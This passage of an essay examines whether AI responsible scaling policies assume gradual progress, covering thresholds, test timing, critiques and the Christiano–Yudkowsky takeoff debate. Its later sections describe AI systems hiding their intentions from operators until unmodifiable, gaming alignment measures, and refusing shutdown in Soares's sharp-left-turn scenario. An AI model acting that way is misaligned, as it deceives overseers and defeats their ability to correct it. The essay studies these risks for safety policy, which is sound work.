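# Are If-Then Commitments Neutral Between Views of AI Risk, or Do They Assume Gradual Progress?

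## What if-then commitments are and what gradual progress means

An if-then commitment is a promise about artificial intelligence that takes effect only when a stated condition comes true. A developer promises that if one of its models has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will have certain protective measures in place, and will hold the model back or stop building it until they are. The AI company Anthropic published the first set of such promises in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), now a common name for any developer's set. Twelve companies had published safety policies of this general kind by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and helped devise the format. Nine of the twelve policies set thresholds of dangerous ability, and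 eight state conditions under which the company would halt development.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on if-then commitments in 2023 and is married to Anthropic's president, wrote out one in detail in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in 2024. The commitment concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and fewer still want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that expertise to anyone who wanted to make them.

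The commitment starts from a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, the level of dangerous ability that triggers the rest of the commitment. Here a model crosses it when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky's notes specify a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and define a "substantial" chance as something like more than 10 percent. The threshold is therefore well below the ability to help anybody succeed reliably.

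The commitment also needs a test. Ideally, researchers would give determined novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had only search engines and textbooks. Since nobody can run that experiment, researchers can instead have novices work with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties, or have a human expert play the part of the AI over a chat channel to find out where advice helps most. They can also ask the model biology questions, and in 2024 developers mostly did something like this. Such questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is very unlikely to be capable of it, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Partly for this reason, developers leave a safety buffer, a deliberate gap between the test result that triggers action and the ability that is dangerous.

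If the model has the ability, two safeguards are required. Even a determined user must be reliably unable to get the advice out of it, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Keeping users from getting the advice achieves little unless the weights are also secure, because anyone who has them can train the model to stop refusing.

The last part is the delay. A developer that cannot provide these safeguards should not deploy or even store the model, which in practice means pausing development once the warning signs appear. Anthropic's policy had the same structure until the company rewrote it in 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the earlier version's capability levels, the measures each level required, and its commitment to pause.

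### Neutral about what?

Supporters present if-then commitments as common ground between people who expect catastrophe from AI and people who do not. Whether the supporters are right depends on what the commitments are supposed to be neutral about.

An if-then commitment might be neutral about how likely or how near the danger is, and the case for this is good. Someone who thinks the weapon-advising model will arrive next year can expect the commitment to bring strong safeguards soon, and someone who thinks it will never arrive can expect little more than some testing. Painter (2025), who leads METR's policy work, makes the same point in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, arguing that sceptics have little to object to because the policy requires no intervention if they are correct. The buffer complicates this a little. Because safeguards start before anyone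 has shown the danger to be real, a sceptic may have to accept them in response to a false alarm.

The if-then format is not neutral about which kind of danger AI poses, and Karnofsky never claimed it was. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends it for discrete catastrophes that people can prevent, and suggests that harms which build up through many small incidents may be better handled by watching for them and reacting. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, narrows the scope further. He argues that a threshold is worth having if the danger could plausibly do tens or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, if quick and cheap measures would not remove it, and if someone could design a demanding test for it. Six candidates meet these criteria: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattack, one for mass persuasion and one for AI that automates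 AI research.

The third possibility, and the main subject of the dispute, is that if-then commitments are neutral about the shape of AI progress. The wording of a commitment doesn't mention a rate of progress, but carrying it out takes time, because someone has to run the test, interpret the result and build the safeguards while models keep improving. Critics argue that this sequence presupposes the gradualist view, on which AI becomes dangerous in steps that are small, slow and visible enough for people to notice and respond. If they are right, anyone who expects danger to arrive suddenly concedes the central point by accepting the if-then format.

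### Speed and continuity

Much of the argument goes wrong by confusing slow progress with progress in small steps. Speed is how much AI improves per month or year. Continuity depends on the size of the step from one system to the next, and progress is continuous if no system is far above the trend set by its predecessors.

*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) illustrates the difference with software that generates pictures of faces. In 2014 one family of programs produced poor black-and-white images, and by late 2018 its descendants produced nearly photorealistic ones. Each paper made minor improvements on the last and used more computing power, and no project leapt ahead. The progress was continuous and also very fast. Progress can also be slow and discontinuous, as it would be if a field stood still for a decade and then jumped.

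The usual terms make this easy to miss. Researchers call the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it "takeoff", and many say "slow takeoff" when they mean a continuous one. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon objects that newcomers will naturally take this to mean more calendar time. A continuous takeoff may leave less, because each generation of AI helps to build the next and the acceleration begins early, whereas in a sharp takeoff AI contributes little to AI research until near the end. Raemon only weakly expects a continuous takeoff to be faster, but that is enough to show that "slow" is the wrong word.

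In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) rest their safety plans on "approximate continuity". They assume that general ability will not make large jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into producing it. They make no assumption about progress relative to calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research and multiplied the research effort by ten, and progress rose in proportion, a year's worth of improvement would take about five weeks. Ability would rise much faster over time, but no faster than before relative to research effort. Shah and colleagues think there is a significant chance that expert-level automated research would produce a large jump with respect to time while their assumption stayed true.

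The evidence for continuity in Shah and colleagues' sense is fair for general ability. In one analysis they cite, forecasts of broad test scores across a tenfold increase in training computation were off by up to 20 percentage points, which is imprecise but leaves little room for a sudden jump from incompetence to expertise. They found only a few cases in which a model family went from guessing to above 90 percent on a task in one step, and the two they describe involved roughly a tenfold increase in computation or more. But capability thresholds concern particular abilities, which are much less predictable than averages. Shah and colleagues answer that when one skill improves suddenly, the model usually still lacks other skills it needs to carry out a complex plan. That is plausible for making a weapon, which takes many skills, but less so where a single skill is enough to cause most of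 the harm. They also concede that a new technique for getting more out of a model already in public use could give many people access to untested abilities at once.

### Four conditions and a deadline

An if-then commitment works only if four things are true:

- Ability does not jump over the safety buffer between one test and the next.
- Progress is slow enough, in calendar time, for people to respond.
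- The tests show the danger.
- People act on what the tests show.

Continuity bears on the jump, and speed bears on the response. It is possible to put both into a single inequality. Let the warning time be the calendar time between the first point at which a test could show the danger coming and the point at which the danger is present. Then

warning time > longest wait for the next test + time needed to put safeguards in place.

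The longest wait matters because a model can reach the warning level the day after a test, and nobody will know until the next one.

Suppose a developer sets a buffer worth six months of progress at the ordinary pace, tests its models every three months, and needs two months to build safeguards. In the worst case, testing and building take five months, which leaves one month to spare. If progress becomes twice as fast, the same buffer lasts only three months, and in the worst case the safeguards arrive two months after the danger. The commitment can fail even when each model is only a modest improvement on the last.

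Even a 20 percent speed-up would use up the whole margin, because the six-month buffer is only 1.2 times the five months the developer needs. If the developer tied its tests to progress instead of the calendar, it would test every month and a half at double pace, but it would still need three and a half months and have only three. Testing every two weeks would reduce the time needed to about two and a half months, which fits within the buffer. At triple the ordinary pace, the buffer lasts only two months. The safeguards alone take that long, so no testing schedule would help, and the developer would need a larger buffer or quicker safeguards. Shah and colleagues want AI to do a growing share of the safety work so that people can still react in time when progress accelerates.

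The delay clause is the fallback for such cases. A developer that actually stops when a test comes back positive can take as long as it likes to build safeguards, provided the test came in time. If progress is twice as fast in the example, the test might come too late, because with three months of warning and three months between tests, the result can arrive on the same day as the danger. A pause also stops only that developer's model, not those of other companies.

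In the extreme case, if ability jumps past the whole buffer in one step, there is no warning time, however many uneventful years came before.

The condition about tests can fail because a test may understate or overstate what a model can do. A model may do badly because the testers prompted it poorly or gave it too few tools, or do well because it had memorised similar problems. Anthropic (2026) reported a harder problem when it announced the third version of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The wait in the inequality therefore has to be the time it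 takes to get a usable answer, which can be much longer than the interval between test dates.

Even if progress is gradual, developers may not act on their commitments. The Carnegie Endowment primer says that voluntary commitments would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and that they would need regulation behind them. It also allows for an escape clause that lets a developer continue if a rival that has made no such commitment is close to building more capable models.

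### The dangers in question

How much each condition matters depends on the danger. In misuse, the AI helps a person who sets out to do harm, such as a novice trying to build a weapon or a hacker attacking a power grid. METR finds that biological weapons and cyberattacks are among the threats company policies most often cover. These threats suit if-then commitments best because testers can give the model a version of the task and see how far it gets.

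Misaligned AI is AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, and the fear is that a capable enough system would take control from people altogether. Tests are less reliable for this risk because the system might have a reason to behave well until nobody can modify it. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* argues that people can catch misbehaving systems as they appear and shut them down if each system is only slightly better than the ones that monitor it, but that if one system suddenly leaps ahead, its developers must have got its values right the first time.

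A feedback loop in AI research is dangerous mainly because it would shorten the warning time for every other threshold at once. Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that the leading research teams had at most a few hundred people each, and that AI able to replace them could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more researchers. Painter adds that once AI systems can improve themselves, a developer can hardly claim to know what those systems will remain unable to do.

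The remaining danger is a slow loss of human influence, in which people and institutions hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for sensible reasons, until they can no longer steer the outcome. This would be what Shah and colleagues call a structural risk, a harm that arises between many actors and that no change to one person's conduct or one system's safety controls would have prevented. Their technical plan doesn't cover such risks. It is hard to write an if-then commitment for this danger even when progress is slow and continuous, because there may be no particular level of AI ability at which to set the threshold.

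## The 2023 proposal offered to optimists and pessimists alike

On 26 September 2023, just after Anthropic published its policy, the nonprofit ARC Evals (now METR) made a general case for responsible scaling policies. In its summary, it described them as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry about catastrophe. The two groups would not have to agree on how likely the danger was, because developers would measure what their models could do and pause if specific dangerous abilities appeared before the protections were ready.

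A month later, on 26 October, the group edited the page. The current text of METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* no longer includes the phrase about a middle ground. It says instead that RSPs should appeal to both camps because they are desirable under both high and low estimates of risk. In a footnote, the group explained that readers had worried the first version would seem to offer RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if an immediate pause could be achieved globally and reliably. The new version also says that voluntary commitments will not be enough.

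The tone is more modest, but the claim of neutrality is stronger. People who meet on middle ground each give something up, but if a policy is desirable on either estimate of risk, each side would choose it without compromising. METR attached a condition to this claim that the September summary did not have, saying that developers should halt where dangerous abilities appear and continue where they don't, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!"

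METR also gave two slightly different descriptions of the cases in which development continues. In the summary, the worries "have not yet emerged", and further down they "were overblown". A test of this year's model can support only the first description, because next year's model may be different.

### Why both sides were supposed to agree

*The current state of RSPs* says that people who disagree about when warning signs will appear may still agree on how to respond to particular ones. As long as tests reveal any dangerous ability in time, a developer that follows its policy will stop if the pessimist is right and continue if the optimist is right. Both can therefore expect the policy to do roughly what they want, without either having to persuade the other.

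In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy, made the same case to sceptics as Painter, that a policy never restricts models that never reach its thresholds. He also thought it was a good time to ask for promises about future models, because he expected companies and governments to give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. He argued that campaigners for a pause presumably had some condition in mind for ending it, and should press developers to write it into their policies.

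A hypothetical example shows how much depends on METR's condition about accuracy. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the next model is dangerous, and an optimist thinks the chance is 1 percent. If the test misses one dangerous model in five, the pessimist sees a 10 percent chance that the developer will continue with a dangerous model, while the optimist sees a 0.2 percent chance. A stricter test might miss only one dangerous model in fifty but wrongly flag three harmless ones in ten. The pessimist's figure would then fall to 1 percent, but the optimist would see about a 30 percent chance of a needless halt.

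A perfect test would satisfy both optimists and pessimists, but with an imperfect one they would disagree about how strict it should be, because they disagree about how likely the danger is. METR acknowledged that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably catch early warnings without constant false alarms. One supporter of the proposal later concluded that nobody knows how to write an RSP that is predictably neither far too aggressive nor very weak.

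### A coalition with the less worried

In October 2023, Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something broadly similar, at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on the current path. He put the chance that AI would transform the world within a few years at more than 10 percent, and thought that adequate protections could not be ready by then. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, governments would enforce a global pause on making general-purpose AI more capable, and would extend it to the most relevant chips and algorithms. That pause would have begun at once, without waiting for a positive test result.

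Few people shared Karnofsky's views, and he was unsure whether a partial pause would help, because researchers might move to countries without one, and if a badly designed ban collapsed, progress afterwards might be extraordinarily fast. RSPs could attract support from people who would never back an immediate pause. Some thought the risks far-fetched, some thought developers would solve the safety problems as they went along, and others thought the risks small enough that staying ahead of rival countries mattered more. Karnofsky hoped that a broad consensus on pausing under certain conditions would make good regulation easier to pass.

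Everyone on that list is less worried than Karnofsky. Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards for European and international bodies and posts as simeon_c, replied that RSPs were therefore a good compromise only with people "more optimistic than me". He noted that pessimists had already pushed back hard. Karnofsky answered that he had meant a compromise with people who wanted less caution, since that was the most likely way to make progress.

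Karnofsky offered pessimists a different argument. He wrote that people can accept some grounds for a pause without ruling out others. Someone who wants to stop today can support a promise to stop later and keep campaigning. This is a good reply to the charge that pessimists concede their case by signing up, but it holds only while everyone treats the policy as a minimum. Karnofsky thought the risk that governments would treat RSPs as sufficient was fairly low, because the industry's policy would serve as a minimum where voters wanted stricter rules, and even a conditional pause would be a gain where they didn't.

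### What the pessimists replied

One commenter on the original proposal objected that developers can make promises conditional only on the risks they notice, not on all the risks that exist. Tests can show that a model is dangerous, the commenter argued, but they can't show that a model is safe without fundamental breakthroughs in understanding AI. The commenter thought an RSP might still be sensible for a single company but was inadequate as a target for global coordination.

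Hubinger's post partly answers this. He separates tests of whether a model could do something if it tried from tests of whether it would try. He thought researchers could make the "could" tests reliable with careful engineering and fine-tuning (further training on the task being tested). Those tests are enough for a model too weak to take control from people. Hubinger conceded that nobody knew what evidence would show that a stronger model was safe. He wanted policies to leave that part explicitly blank, and developers to stop at that point until they understood their models' inner workings well enough to fill it in. A pessimist could accept this, provided the tests detect a model capable of a takeover before it is in a position to attempt one.

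The commenters disagreed about whether they would. One was about 95 percent confident that testers could get around the problem of models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, because hiding its abilities would be hard for a model trained mainly to predict text. The objector replied that testers can be wrong without being deceived. A model might follow habits that produce good behaviour in every test, then behave quite differently once it has real influence, because no test gave it any.

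Another reader expected developers to choose some measures of misalignment, train their models to meet them, and then scale up systems that merely looked safe. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A participant in the discussion was optimistic that developers could set thresholds well below the dangerous level and that these would be hard to game. That answer relies on the safety buffer, so it holds only if models' abilities don't jump past it.

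Pause campaigners also objected to where RSPs place the burden of proof. Under an RSP, development continues until a test gives a reason to stop. A defender of the open letter that had called for a pause earlier in 2023 told Hubinger that developers should instead have to show outsiders that the next step was safe before taking it. A company that decides for itself when to resume is under the same competitive pressure that made it hurry before.

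### RSPs and ordinary risk management

The most detailed critique is Campos's *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, published as simeon_c (2023). In other dangerous industries, he argued, managers begin by stating how much risk is acceptable, in both likelihood and severity. They then search systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimate each risk and reduce it until it falls within the limit. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage to one in 10,000 years.

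RSPs have no such number. They start from an ability that a test can detect, and Campos thought this left too much unexplained. ARC Evals had suggested a biological threshold at which most people with a life sciences degree could, with AI help, match a specialist. He asked whether it would be acceptable if only a tenth of them could. Anthropic had called it "unlikely" that a model at ASL-3, the level at which its policy required stronger safeguards, could survive on its own outside the company. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a thousand. He informally polled forecasters and safety researchers he knew, who put the yearly chance of human extinction from such a system at several percent, and as high as 5 percent. The poll is weak evidence, but Anthropic had published no estimate to compare with it.

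Campos also attacked the escape clause in METR's version, which in some scenarios let a developer keep scaling if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and said it nullified the commitment, because every company believes it is one of the good ones. If the state was so inattentive that a company had to play the white knight, notifying the state would not deter much.

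Hubinger replied that he agreed existing RSPs were insufficient. He saw the real dispute as whether adopting them would make better regulation easier to obtain later. He suspected that Campos disagreed because Campos expected very short timelines or a fast takeoff, which would leave no opportunity to revise the rules. Hubinger himself expected new opportunities to keep arising quickly as AI became more important to the economy. Campos had indeed written that if supporters were relying on long timelines when they promised to raise standards over time, they should say so.

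This exchange shows a second way the proposal depends on the speed of AI progress. Developers need time to test a model and build safeguards, but supporters also needed time to improve the policies themselves. METR expected a few companies to adopt reasonably strong first versions within months, outsiders to criticise them, developers to learn from using them, and regulators to borrow what worked. AI could advance too fast for this plan to work even if every test gave the right answer.

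Later evidence partly supports Campos. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which he helped to write, scored the policies of twelve companies. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The scale reflects the critics' own idea of good risk management, but that does not easily explain why the median company fell so far short of practices that others had already adopted.

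Some supporters openly acknowledged that danger would remain. Paul Christiano, who contributed many of the ideas behind RSPs, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a very good RSP could reduce risk perhaps tenfold, partly because he expected clear warning signs before a catastrophe. He acknowledged that a more pessimistic person might still put the risk of global catastrophe at 10 percent or more even if every developer followed a very good RSP.

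Karnofsky made a narrower claim in the 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer. He called a commitment about weapons advice "an appealing compromise" between people who expect that one ability imminently and people who think it may never come. He conceded that the framework probably cannot be conservative enough for some people who consider the risks huge and imminent, because testers can never completely rule out that a model has a dangerous ability or that later improvements will give it one. He added that if extreme dangers arrived within a few years, nobody should assume that if-then commitments would be developed enough to contain them. He also acknowledged that some people on the other side think it is never useful to weigh the costs and benefits of an innovation in advance.

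### Did the coalition form?

Agreement among companies seemed to form quickly. In May 2024, sixteen companies from places including the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East signed the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

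Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a policy by the end of 2025. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six had published no framework, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, while IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine leading companies in July 2026, found no published framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu (now Z.ai), and urged Mistral to publish a full one. According to the institute, Mistral's leaders play down the dangers of advanced AI. A conditional promise should require very little of such sceptics, and Mistral did make the promise at Seoul, but it had not followed through two years later.

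The companies that did publish frameworks agreed on less than their common format suggests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that thresholds differ substantially in the risks they cover and in how precisely companies define them. Companies often rely on internal tests that outsiders can't check, so a company with lenient thresholds can claim much the same commitment as one with strict thresholds. We would expect this from the argument about imperfect tests. People with different views of the risk can agree to stop at a threshold more easily than they can agree on where to put it.

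Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework and comply with it, so the existence of a framework is also weaker evidence of agreement than it was. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned the part that mattered most to pessimists, their pledges to pause on their own, and that some of them cited what competitors might do. The institute, which had organised the 2023 call for a pause, urged Anthropic to restore its pause commitments. At least some pessimists, then, had come to value conditional promises as a minimum, much as Karnofsky had hoped.

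The best evidence on expert opinion is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 experts, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. The survey recorded respondents' sector and country but not how dangerous they thought AI was, so it can't show directly whether optimists and pessimists agreed. The researchers also didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have made support for them look stronger than it was.

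| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds should show when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Developers should pause if they cross a threshold and cannot provide adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

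The experts strongly supported using thresholds to trigger safeguards. Support for using them to stop development was weaker, and the statement that thresholds should decide a pause was among the most divisive. The experts firmly rejected letting companies choose the thresholds, even temporarily, although RSPs largely began that way. They also shared the critics' doubts about measurement. Schuett and colleagues found a mean agreement of 1.20 that thresholds are vulnerable to Goodhart's law and 1.21 that the limitations of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate. Mean agreement with using those thresholds to trigger safeguards was also 1.21.

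## The debate over slow and fast takeoff behind responsible scaling

Whether tests can give warning in time depends partly on how gradually AI progresses, which researchers had debated for fifteen years before Anthropic published the first RSP. Paul Christiano argued that progress would be gradual and later designed much of the RSP format, so readers might naturally suspect that the format assumes gradual progress.

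### From Hanson to Christiano

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, on a blog. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the dispute, Hanson expected AI to change the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, over decades, with each invention making others possible and no single turning point. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own abilities would carry it far beyond people within a few hours to a few years.

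Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain copying. Christiano made the case for gradual change without that assumption in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), and offered a testable prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now grows just under 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. If Christiano is right, the change will be obvious to everyone before it reaches its most extreme stage.

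Christiano's argument for slow takeoff has two premises. The first is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so a slightly worse system should come before each very powerful one. The second is that the slightly worse system would have almost as large an effect on the world. Christiano thought this reasoning had a great track record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

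Christiano thought the best argument against his view came from evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans build spacecraft and chimpanzees don't. If the AI just short of human level is like a chimpanzee, it will be of little use to anyone, and takeoff will look sudden. Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could easily leave simple improvements unmade. But AI companies are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should find such improvements early.

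### Yudkowsky's replies

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage, then discussed it with him. In the transcript, published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come before each powerful one, but denies that the weaker one will have nearly the same effect.

His example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of material that physicists assembled at the University of Chicago. An hour before it could sustain a chain reaction, the pile was nearly critical but produced very little power. Whether the reaction sustains itself depends on the multiplication factor, the number of neutrons in each generation divided by the number in the one before. With a factor of 0.999, only about one neutron in 22,000 is left after 10,000 generations. Raising the factor by 0.2 percent, to 1.001, instead leaves about 22,000 times as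 many neutrons as at the start.

Yudkowsky used this comparison against Christiano's claim that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. He said that may be true, but the mediocre version might come only a month earlier. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* disputes the comparison. AI has no equivalent of neutrons being lost, so any system that can keep improving itself is already "critical" in some sense, and the open question is how quickly it improves. AI coding tools were probably already making research a little easier in 2022, and superintelligence did not follow within days. On this account, Yudkowsky needs specific evidence for his view, because it requires that AI helps a little, that better AI then adds nothing for a long stretch, and that superintelligence suddenly follows.

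The reactor example works better as an argument about measurement. Anyone who could measure the multiplication factor and knew that the danger began at 1 could have set a threshold at 0.99 and stopped there. With AI, nobody knows in advance which smooth measure to watch or which value matters. Language models had been getting steadily better at predicting text for years, but nobody could tell from that trend when a model would be able to do arithmetic or design a weapon. Yudkowsky conceded that smooth trends could have predicted the jumps if people had already learned where on the trend they came by watching AI develop on a few other planets.

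Christiano replied by asking Yudkowsky to name a measure he did care about, and said he would happily predict gradual progress on that too. Capability thresholds are an attempt to name such measures. They are based on how much a model helps with weapons or how well it hacks, rather than how well it predicts text, which addresses part of Yudkowsky's objection. Testers still have to guess how high a score is dangerous.

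Yudkowsky's example of concealment is harder to deal with this way. An AI that could hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. An AI that could hide everything might act at once. A slight increase in the ability to conceal could therefore change the behaviour completely, and a test for bad behaviour would have found none in the weaker system.

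Yudkowsky also expected no warning from the economy. Regulations and slow institutions would keep useful AI out of most industries, so growth would stay at around 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead". And he doubted that people would respond well even to a visible danger. Christiano had written that everyone would probably be "freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, when rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. This objection would apply to an RSP even if AI progressed as Christiano expected.

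On the chimpanzee example, Yudkowsky granted that progress should look somewhat different when developers are deliberately trying to build general ability. But he argued that evolution had shown that a fairly small change to a brain suited to chimpanzee problems can produce one that handles almost any problem, and he saw no reason to assume AI developers would never come across a similar change. The example shows that such a jump is possible, but a single case from a very different process is little evidence of how likely it is.

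The debate ended without a clear result. Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of it looking for a prediction they disagreed on and had trouble finding one, because both expected steady growth, though Yudkowsky expected it to end suddenly. They later found that Yudkowsky thought an early AI victory at the International Mathematical Olympiad slightly more likely than Christiano did, but this is only distantly related to takeoff. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Christiano's economic test would resolve in his favor fell by about 4 percent after the debate, to 69 percent. In an informal survey on a nine-point scale from Christiano's view to Yudkowsky's, the median answer moved from 5 to 7. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

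### Continuous and still fast

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, quantified the gradualist view in January 2023. His model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* assumes that AI's abilities rise continuously with effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He weighted tasks by what people earn for doing them, and counted a task only if companies could profitably automate it with less than a year of adjustment.

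His best guess was that doing all the tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20 percent of them. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and possibly a hundredfold, because investment would rise and AI would speed up AI research. Crossing the gap would take almost six years at fivefold growth a year, or two years at a hundredfold.

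Davidson gave these estimates, which he stressed were not robust:

| Length of takeoff | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | about 10% |
| Less than 1 year | about 25% |
| Less than 3 years | about 50% |
| Less than 10 years | about 80% |

Suppose a developer's safety buffer covers a tenfold increase in effective compute. If a 10,000-fold increase takes three years at an even pace, the buffer lasts nine months. If it takes one year, the buffer lasts three months, and if it takes three months, about three weeks. So even if Christiano is right that a slightly worse system always comes first, a developer could still have too little time to build safeguards.

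Davidson thought Christiano's essay argued well for continuity, but he still put the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at about 15 percent, even without any sudden jump. His model leaves out some kinds of discontinuity, so it can't show that Yudkowsky was wrong about them.

The results also depend heavily on how hard human-level AI is to build. Davidson's median estimate was that training it with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 computational operations. Lowering that median to 10^31 raised the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year from about 25 to about 40 percent. So people who come to expect human-level AI sooner because it looks easier to build should also expect less time to respond once it is close.

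In the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson applied Christiano's economic test to history. He divided each doubling time of the world economy by the next one, counting a ratio of 4 or more as fast takeoff. The ratios were between 2 and 3 from 1500 to 1913, and have all been below 2 since then. This supports Christiano, although the economy may have sped up more sharply around the invention of agriculture, and none of these periods had machines that could do research. Davidson's best guess was that takeoff would bring a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, with a better than 20 percent chance of one above 8.

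Christiano also warned that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous abilities do. He gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. This is a partial concession to Yudkowsky and a good reason to test models directly. Tests under an RSP don't depend on economic statistics, so they could give a warning earlier than the four-year doubling in Christiano's test.

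### The sharp left turn

The takeoff debate was mostly about how fast AI systems' abilities would grow, but danger can rise suddenly even when ability doesn't. Davidson expected that if AI systems were misaligned, their effect on the world could increase very suddenly when they realised they could take control together. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a reason the systems' developers might not have noticed anything was wrong.

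In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argued that ability generalises further than alignment does, so an AI may become good at things far outside its training while the good behaviour it learned there fails to carry over. He called this the "sharp left turn". His main analogy is again with evolution. Natural selection favoured apes whose hunger and sex drive helped them reproduce. When their descendants became clever enough to understand reproductive fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, but invented condoms and went on enjoying good food.

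Soares expected an AI's abilities to outpace its alignment, because many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done. Nothing similar pulls an AI's goals toward the ones its developers intended. Greater ability may even work against some of the training, since an AI that can plan well may recognise that being shut down would interfere with almost anything it is trying to do.

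Soares imagined a company that trains an AI in many video games and simulated environments. The AI pursues objectives that its operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes capable in new areas and is no longer willing to be shut down. Soares expected AI systems to score better and better on measures of alignment before this happened, and he thought the scores would create a false sense of security.

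Soares expected ability to leap forward at the same moment, but the failure he described could make a model suddenly more dangerous even if its ability grew gradually. Suppose a model gets better at planning and concealment by the same small amount each month. Its behaviour could still change abruptly in the month when it first gains more by disobeying than by obeying, as in Yudkowsky's example.

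It is hard to judge how seriously to take this. Soares acknowledged that he was summarising his position more than arguing for it, and that human developers have a better chance than natural selection did because they can foresee the problem. He also admitted that he expected little further evidence in advance, so sceptics would probably stay unconvinced until it was too late. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than ability. Its author traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people would supervise the AI, and ended up mostly pessimistic.

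Soares's argument casts doubt on the safeguards, but not on Hubinger's tests of what a model could do. If Soares is right, a model's good behavior at one level of ability would be poor evidence of how it would behave at the next, however small the step between them.

### From the forecast to the policy

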